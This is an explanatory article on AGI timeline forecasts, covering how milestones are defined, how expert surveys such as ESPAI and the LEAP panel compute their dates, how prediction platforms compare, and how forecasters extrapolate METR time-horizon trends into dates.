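# Predicting when AGI will arrive: expert forecasts, informal judgement and the limits of public evidence

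## What does an AGI timeline claim?

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters set different thresholds for this, so a date means little without the forecaster's definition. Academics, forecasting organisations, bloggers and the heads of AI companies all publish timelines.

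Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Six months earlier, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters, had put AGI at 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Some of this gap is real disagreement about AI, and the rest arises because the two groups forecast different events, under different conditions, and sum up their views with different statistics.

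### From a distribution to a date

A full timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for each future year, the probability that a stated milestone arrives in that year. Suppose a forecaster allows for only six possible years.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2035 | 20% | 75% |
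| 2045 | 15% | 90% |
| 2070 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median is 2030, the first year by which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is 2036.5. So a person with a single set of beliefs can truthfully name 2028, 2030 or 2036.

The three usually fall in this order for AI forecasts because arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come very late. The mean is the least stable. If the forecaster moves the last 10% from 2070 to 2100, the mean rises by three years and the median does not change. If the forecaster instead assigns that 10% to "never", the mean is undefined. Forecasters therefore tend to publish medians, and the careful ones add a range. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 10% chance of full automation of coding by mid-2027,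 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The last two dates are more than fifty years apart, compared with five years for the first two.

Confusion between mode and median has shaped the public argument. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, or mode, and that their medians were somewhat later. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on a co-author's blog, Astral Codex Ten, says the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s.

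Several newspapers then compared the old mode with newer medians and reported a postponement. Some also mistook Lifland's model settings for Kokotajlo's views, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median AGI date moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. Both men did come to expect AGI later, but part of the shift measured from 2027 came from comparing a mode with a median.

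Most timelines also carry a condition. Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. If one treats the panel's figures as a single person's distribution, the probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%. The probability by 2065, the panel's conditional 75% point, is 60%, so the unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065.

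### The milestones

People who talk about AGI timelines sometimes mean different kinds of event. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the development of a system with particular capabilities, some effect in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, more simply describes three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then enters widely used products, and later measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

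Most forecasting methods target the first stage, but even there the milestones differ considerably. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI in its models with narrower milestones. Three of these, Automated Coder (AC), Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), recur throughout the recent debate. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the plainest definition of AC. Academic surveys more often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines. The table lists the milestones roughly from least to most demanding.

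| Milestone | Work the AI must do | Standard | Cost and availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Software engineering at a leading AI company | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AIs | May exist only inside the company |
| SAR | AI research, coding included | The company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | May exist only inside the company |
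| AGI, as LEAP defines it | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as top human experts | May exist only inside the company |
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers, without human help | Cheaper than human workers; feasible, though not necessarily in use |

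The AC test compares AI working alone with people working without AI. A company could pass it and still employ engineers, because people and AI together may do better than either alone. The AI Futures Project's formal model also limits an AC to 5% of the company's computing power, which rules out a system that needs more than that to code well.

A SAR adds research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. It must also qualify as an AC, so it cannot arrive before an AC does. TED-AI extends the standard from AI research to nearly all cognitive tasks. The model's version of TED-AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

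LEAP's AGI is harder to place in the sequence. It requires less skill than TED-AI, but it excludes any system that its maker keeps private or that costs ten times as much as a human to run. A TED-AI could therefore exist for some time before LEAP's AGI did. The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary also gives two different skill levels for LEAP's AGI. The main text uses the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote uses top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

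HLMI sets the highest standard because its wording makes no exception for physical work, such as wiring a house, and the machines must cost less than human workers. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which Sarma and colleagues cite, used the same term for a far lower standard, requiring machines to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

### How far wording alone can move the date

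The clearest evidence that definitions matter is a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. In it, 1,714 respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines working without help could do any task to a higher standard than people and at lower cost. Another 774 answered a question about the full automation of labour, which is achieved when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

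The two events should be close together. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed a gap of more than sixty years. The gap is much narrower at the early end of the distributions, where the forecasts reached a 10% probability in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The change of wording mostly affected the later part of the distributions, where respondents had the least evidence.

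Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several explanations. The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the labour question did not. The labour question, unlike the HLMI question, came after a series of questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction. If either of the last two explanations is right, the groups were forecasting different events, whereas the first two involve differences between the questions other than their definitions.

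Whichever explanation is right, two forecasts can differ by a few decades without any disagreement about AI. Someone who quotes 2047 as the date when "experts expect AGI" has chosen one of two answers from the same survey, and the other is 69 years later.

### Checking a forecast against events

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if someone has set a rule in advance for what counts as the event happening, which forecasters call the question's resolution. LEAP's AGI question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists, so strictly speaking its respondents are predicting a future vote. Prediction platforms, where large numbers of people bet or post probabilities, need criteria that an outsider can verify. Sarma and colleagues argue that this requirement narrows what counts as AGI and probably makes the platforms' forecast dates earlier.

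Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Checking this takes many resolved questions, so most evidence on calibration comes from short-range forecasts. This is also why researchers are interested in superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments.

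The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% and 70% to two events that happen and 60% to one that does not. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, which average about 0.153. A forecaster with perfect foresight would score 0, and one who answers 50% to every question would score 0.25.

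Squared probabilities are hard to read, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. The forecaster above gets about 61%, compared with 50% for someone who always forecasts 50% and 100% for perfect forecasts.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast very useful, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If half of a set of events occur, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another who sorts the same events into likely and unlikely, gives them 80% and 20%, and is right four times in five is equally well calibrated but scores 0.16.

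Scoring an AGI timeline this way requires splitting it into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2030. The invented forecaster gave that a 55% probability, which would score 0.2025 if AGI arrives by then and 0.3025 if it doesn't. Either result alone would be very weak evidence about the forecaster's skill.

### Measures of progress

AGI cannot yet be observed, so forecasters work from things they can measure now. One such measure is the time horizon, published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human professional two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a long horizon does not directly measure ability in law or medicine.

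The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to place models on a single scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, computes its own version, the AECI.

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work. An uplift of 1 means no effect, and an uplift of 3 means the work goes three times as fast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) project the uplift of software engineers by tracking uplift minus one, the part that AI contributes. They prefer this to time horizons for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, partly because nobody knows what time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder.

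AI R&D acceleration is a separate measure of how much faster AI capabilities improve than at some earlier reference rate. AI may cause only part of it, since a company can also speed up by buying chips or hiring. Doubling every researcher's output does not double the pace of progress, because the experiments still share the same computers. So an acceleration of 1.7 is a much larger effect than an uplift of 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues stress.

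### Who is forecasting, and from what

Published timelines come from formal forecasts, models or informal judgement. A formal forecast gives a probability for a defined milestone, with a resolution rule and a recorded date, so that others can score it later. LEAP collects such forecasts. A model-based forecast calculates dates from assumptions, such as how fast time horizons grow and how much computing power companies will buy. Informal judgement covers the rest, from an executive's remark that AGI is a few years off to an essayist's considered hunch. These judgements often can't be scored because they lack a definition, a probability or both.

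Model output and personal judgement are not fully separate. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the values in its model and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its members also publish "all-things-considered" views beside the model's output. In December 2025 the model, with Lifland's settings, produced a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. A reader who sees only one of those dates should check whether it is the model's output or Lifland's adjusted view.

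Forecasts also differ in the evidence they use. An externally inferred timeline rests only on public evidence, without access to a company's unreleased models or internal data. Sarma and colleagues took this approach, using published research, surveys and market data, although they decline to name a date of their own. Many well-known forecasts are not based purely on public evidence. LEAP's panel includes industry leaders, some of whom may have information that other panellists lack. Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI, wrote in December 2025 that some private information inclined him towards somewhat shorter timelines. He did not say what it was, so readers could not judge whether it justified a shorter forecast.

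## What do surveys and forecasting panels say, and how are their numbers made?

The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is calculated from the answers of 1,714 researchers, who each gave three numbers. Some choices about how to combine such answers can move the result by decades. The answers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016.

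### Who answers the researcher survey

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML and drew 352 and 738 respondents. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. They took about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022, found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and offered each person $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) answered.

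AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives a response rate of about 17% for 2022, compared with 4% for another recent survey of AI researchers. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who ignored the invitation would have answered differently. To limit this bias, the invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question also reached the end, so few people quit because they objected to the questions.

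AI Impacts also compared the response rates of different groups. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. A fully representative sample might therefore give a slightly earlier date. This check relies on traits that can be looked up, such as education and gender, so it cannot detect researchers who didn't respond because of what they think about AI forecasts.

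### From three numbers to a curve

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone has been reached. The other half estimate the chance that it will be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. The HLMI question uses 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an early round that AI Impacts has kept so that rounds stay comparable.

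Each person's three answers leave most years without a probability. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20, for example, has not given one for year 12. Grace and colleagues fill the gaps by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This family of curves starts at zero and can have a long right tail, which suits an event that cannot happen in the past but may happen very late. The researchers then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The average passes 50% in 2047.

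Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) to find out which of these steps matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through three points, and some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, cutting the chance of it not happening by then from one in ten to about one in 5,000. This happened because the curves were fitted by minimising squared differences between probabilities, and on that measure 90% and 99.98% are fairly close. However, when Adamczewski used flexible curves that match all three points exactly, the group result barely changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

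How respondents' answers are combined matters more. Suppose three respondents give a milestone a 2%, a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. Their mean is 34% and their median is 10%. In ESPAI, most people likewise give low probabilities for the early years and a minority give high ones, so the mean is higher than the median. For later years, most people are nearly certain the milestone will have arrived, and a sceptical minority pulls the mean below the median. The median curve therefore starts rising later than the mean curve but gets close to 100% sooner.

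Adamczewski uses the median but has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. Its main advantage is convenience, since the median of people's probabilities gives the same curve as the median of their years. Averaging the years does not work because some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which the analysts entered as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is therefore about 457,000 years, compared with a median of 50.

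Adamczewski also merged the question about tasks (HLMI) with the one about occupations (full automation of labour), giving each equal weight. The table shows the year in which each version of the group forecast reaches a given probability.

| Questions used | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
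| Both | Median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 in the middle row is Adamczewski's figure, and Grace and colleagues report 2116.

The argument for merging the two answers is that a single figure would stop readers from picking the one they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both that and the much later date for occupations. The drawback of merging is that the combined date, 2073, is decades away from the answer to either question, and a reader who sees it alone will not learn that the two answers conflict. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the merger and would rather quote the 20% and 80% years than any median.

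These group curves don't show how much the researchers disagree. On the merged questions, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. On occupations, estimates for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. The narrow band around the average in the published charts shows only how precisely the survey measured that average. The researchers seem not to realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot".

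### Asking for a year or for a probability

Respondents were split between two forms of question, and their answers showed a large framing effect, meaning a change caused by wording that should make no difference. Some were asked how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a given level. Their median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Others were asked for the probability of HLMI by a given number of years ahead. Their median answers were 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years, twice as long in both cases.

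The same doubling appears after the curve fitting. The combined forecast of the group asked to name years reaches 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while that of the group asked to name probabilities reaches it after 34 years, in 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives the compromise date of 2047.

The cause is also unknown, but answers to the occupations question suggest that asking for the year when an event will be 90% likely may lead people to assume that it will become likely eventually. Respondents asked for that year for full automation of labour had to name one or refuse the premise, and their median answer was 100 years ahead. When respondents were instead asked how likely full automation was within a given period, doubters could give a low number, and the median answers were 10% within 50 years and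 zero within 10.

Besides the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations, the answers about particular jobs show signs of inconsistency. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers advice organisation, notes that the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and 10% by 2043. Yet the group forecast gives machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task, which presumably includes AI research, by 2047. It is hard to see what single view of the future would produce both forecasts, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because different people answered the two questions and the figures combine their answers differently.

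Changes between survey rounds are more informative than any one date, because the wording stays nearly the same and its effect should largely cancel out. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the wait for HLMI had shortened from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. The forecast date had changed little over that time, from 2061 to 2059, which later corrections to the data made 2060. In the roughly 14 months before the 2023 survey, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

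ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wider choice of venues in 2023 does not explain the shift to earlier forecasts, since respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as the rest. Framing does not explain it either, because even the longer of the two 2023 HLMI forecasts, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title indicates that expectations moved earlier again. The 2047 date reflects what researchers thought in October 2023.

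### The LEAP panel and its AGI date

ESPAI draws a new sample each time, while the LEAP panel surveys the same people every month, so its organisers can see individuals change their minds. The organisers ask experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

For the AGI question, panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. AGI here means a system on sale that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports a median probability of 80% among experts. On the assumption that the panel does reach agreement, the experts gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters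 also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall median is later. It is the year by which the probability of arrival, with the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 counted in, reaches 50%. Writing F for the conditional probability of arrival by a given year, the condition is

0.8 × F = 0.5, so F = 0.625.

The conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. The overall median is the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, halfway between those two values. If the probability rises steadily between those years, the overall median is 2057 or 2058. The same method puts the overall 25% point at about 2042, three years after the conditional one.

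This is an approximation, partly because it assumes a straight line between 2050 and 2065. The 80% and the three dates are also separate medians across the group, and there may be no single expert who holds all four views. An expert who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2100 has no overall median date this century, but their conditional date still counts towards the 2050 median. An exact figure would require working out each expert's overall distribution first, then combining them.

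The institute's summary of the wave gives no AGI date for the public, but other answers show that the public expects slower progress than experts and superforecasters do. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2028 for when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The groups also rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

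### Settling a question by vote

LEAP's AGI definition would be very hard to test directly, because someone would have to compare a system with skilled professionals on most of the tasks in every office occupation. A panel vote avoids this by relying on the judgement of informed people at the time, but it means respondents must predict how other people will see the situation as well as what AI will be able to do. Panellists might take years to agree that a system meets the definition, or might accept one that falls short in a few occupations.

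An earlier LEAP result shows how easily readers can misunderstand such questions. The panel considered several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress, and forecast what share of panellists would say that the world most closely matched each one. The average expert forecast 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

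The share of a panel that experts expect to choose a scenario can differ from the scenario's probability. Suppose every expert is sure that 2030 will look ambiguous and that about a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid. Each answers 25%, although none thinks a majority will choose that scenario. Now suppose every expert sees a 25% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Each again answers 25%, but this time that is also the probability of the scenario. The published average is the same in both cases, so readers can't use it to tell which one applies.

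The pseudonymous blogger titotal and others raised the problem in the discussion of the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The institute then changed both the post and the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to pick the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the original reading in a blog post as "only a 23% chance". Wave 8's AGI question is less prone to this problem because it asks for the probability that the share of panellists will exceed half. The answer is therefore the probability of a definite event, although that event is a vote.

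### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Forecasters who follow AI closely give much earlier dates. Metaculus, a website that lets anyone make predictions and combines them, has collected nearly 2,000 on its main AGI question. According to 80,000 Hours, in February 2026 these averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, the median date was still 50 years away, but between early 2025 and early 2026 the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years further into the future.

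On Metaculus, AGI means a system that meets four conditions, including general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because a system could do most remote jobs but fail on robotics, which lags behind other AI. It also considers the definition too lax because none of the conditions requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four without being able to do most remote jobs.

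Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an exceptional record, used the same definition in 2023 and gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. A year earlier, 33 superforecasters in a separate tournament had also used it, and the median year by which they gave a 25% chance of AGI was 2048.

| Group | Date of forecast | Milestone | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Metaculus's AGI | 2048 | not given |
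| Samotsvety | 2023 | Metaculus's AGI | about 2029 | not given |
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | HLMI, asked as tasks | about 2032 | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Metaculus's AGI | 2029 | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, overall probability | April to May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | about 2042 | about 2057 |

### Why the groups differ by decades

Different definitions explain part of the spread between forecasts. LEAP's experts and Metaculus's users answered within three months of each other, and their medians are more than twenty years apart. LEAP's definition requires a system that can do nearly all the non-physical work of every office profession, cheaply and on the open market, whereas a system that meets Metaculus's definition might not be able to hold most remote jobs. But the tournament superforecasters, Samotsvety and Metaculus's users all forecast the same event, and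 their dates for a 25% chance still range from 2029 to 2048.

Some of the remaining gap is due to timing. The tournament took place before ChatGPT, and Samotsvety moved its predicted date considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023. The rest is probably due to who takes part. People who forecast AI on Metaculus tend to think already that it is important, and 80,000 Hours suspects the same of Samotsvety. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a more extreme case, an opt-in survey that attracted many people with ties to AI safety. About half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Published researchers are a broader group, but Sarma and colleagues warn that they too may tend to be optimistic about their own field.

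This selection is difficult to separate from knowledge, because the people most drawn to AI also know most about it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. The company researchers may have seen evidence that the academics had not, or they may have taken their jobs because they already expected rapid progress.

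*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, reports that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff also report larger time savings, with 59% saying that AI cuts the time a well-suited task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. That experience could explain their optimism, but people who build AI may also have more tasks that suit it.

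AI experts are not necessarily good at forecasting AI, and good forecasters do not necessarily know much about it, so neither group's date for AGI is automatically more credible. ESPAI's respondents in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, and the tournament's superforecasters made predictions about the growth of computing power that soon proved wrong.

The groups also put very different amounts of work into their answers. An ESPAI respondent spends about 15 minutes on the whole survey, which asks when AI will be able to do several tasks, when human-level AI will arrive, and what the risks are. That leaves perhaps a minute or two for the question about human-level AI, and an answer given that quickly is likely to depend on how the question is worded. Samotsvety's members had studied AI at length before they gave their answers. AI Impacts treats the ESPAI dates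 as rough estimates and says they should often prompt more dedicated analysis rather than decisions based on the exact numbers.

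## How do forecasters turn public trends into a date?

Nobody can check the reasoning behind a survey answer that took a minute or two. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend show more of theirs. They choose a measure of AI progress, estimate how fast it is growing, and decide what level of it would count as the milestone. If the growth is exponential, the date follows from one formula:

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ present level)

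Suppose a measure stands at 10, doubles every six months and has to reach 80. It needs three doublings, which take 18 months. If the right target is 160, the extra doubling adds only six months. If the doubling time is really nine months, all three doublings take longer, and the measure reaches 80 in 27 months.

Choosing a measure also takes judgement. Degrees Celsius are equal steps of temperature, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps of capability, so whether progress looks exponential depends on what the forecaster plots. In the AI Futures Project's model, for example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) currently rises by a steady 15 points a year, while the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The same progress therefore looks linear when plotted as ECI and exponential when plotted as revenue.

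### The time horizon and its growth rate

Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon, a measure that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR attributed this to AI agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

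METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024, but it had only six data points for the faster trend. In January 2026 METR revised the test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, the horizon had doubled about every four months across models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months across those from 2025 alone. At the midpoint of 3.5 months, the horizon would grow roughly tenfold a year.

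That essay also argues that the fast pace is temporary. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies used little computing power for it at first and could increase the amount very quickly, but once it takes up a large share of their total, it can grow only as fast as that total. The author expected a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. That had not happened by November 2026, when Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed a report in The Information that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

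Uncertainty in the human completion times has little effect on the estimated growth rate. METR treats the time for each task as exact, although some times come from very few attempts and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that would move a forecast date by about five months.

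Progress may be uneven even when the doubling time is constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A growth rate measured while models were improving within the easier range is a poor guide to later progress.

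The trend also covers a narrow range of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

### Which horizon would mean full automation?

Forecasters have the least evidence to guide them when they choose the target, which starts with picking a success rate. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gives METR's rule of thumb that, of the tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a company could not hand over all of this work.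 Forecasters of automation therefore tend to use the 80% horizon. Todd puts this at about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Forecasters must then decide how long the horizon has to be. Proposals range from a month of human work to several years. The table applies the formula to Opus 4.6's one-hour horizon, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

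| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| One year | 11.0 | Autumn 2029 | June 2032 |
| Three years | 12.6 | April 2030 | Mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has used both of the longer targets. In April 2026 he cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based on his own impression of Opus 4.6. He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the doubling time, a change supported by new measurements, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

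Kokotajlo's median is more than a year earlier than the table's date for a one-year horizon. Much of the difference probably arises because the table assumes that every doubling takes equally long, whereas many forecasters expect growth to become superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, eleven doublings take 27 months instead of 44, and the one-year horizon arrives in May 2028. Under that assumption, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length by mid-2029, and choosing a three-year target instead of a one-year target would barely change the date.

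The argument for superexponential growth is that long tasks depend on general skills. An AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need little more to keep going for several months. A reader of Todd's essay objected that a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well can't necessarily direct a project lasting years. Longer tasks are also slower to learn from, because each practice attempt takes more time.

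In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained why he disagreed with Kokotajlo about superexponential growth. He thought it 10% or 15% likely that such growth would halve the average doubling time from the 170 days he expected, before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% success. He put Kokotajlo's estimate at about 35%. Greenblatt argued that a plain exponential still fitted the data well, and that even humans need the skills that carry over to much longer projects only for tasks that take a few months, rather than a day or a week.

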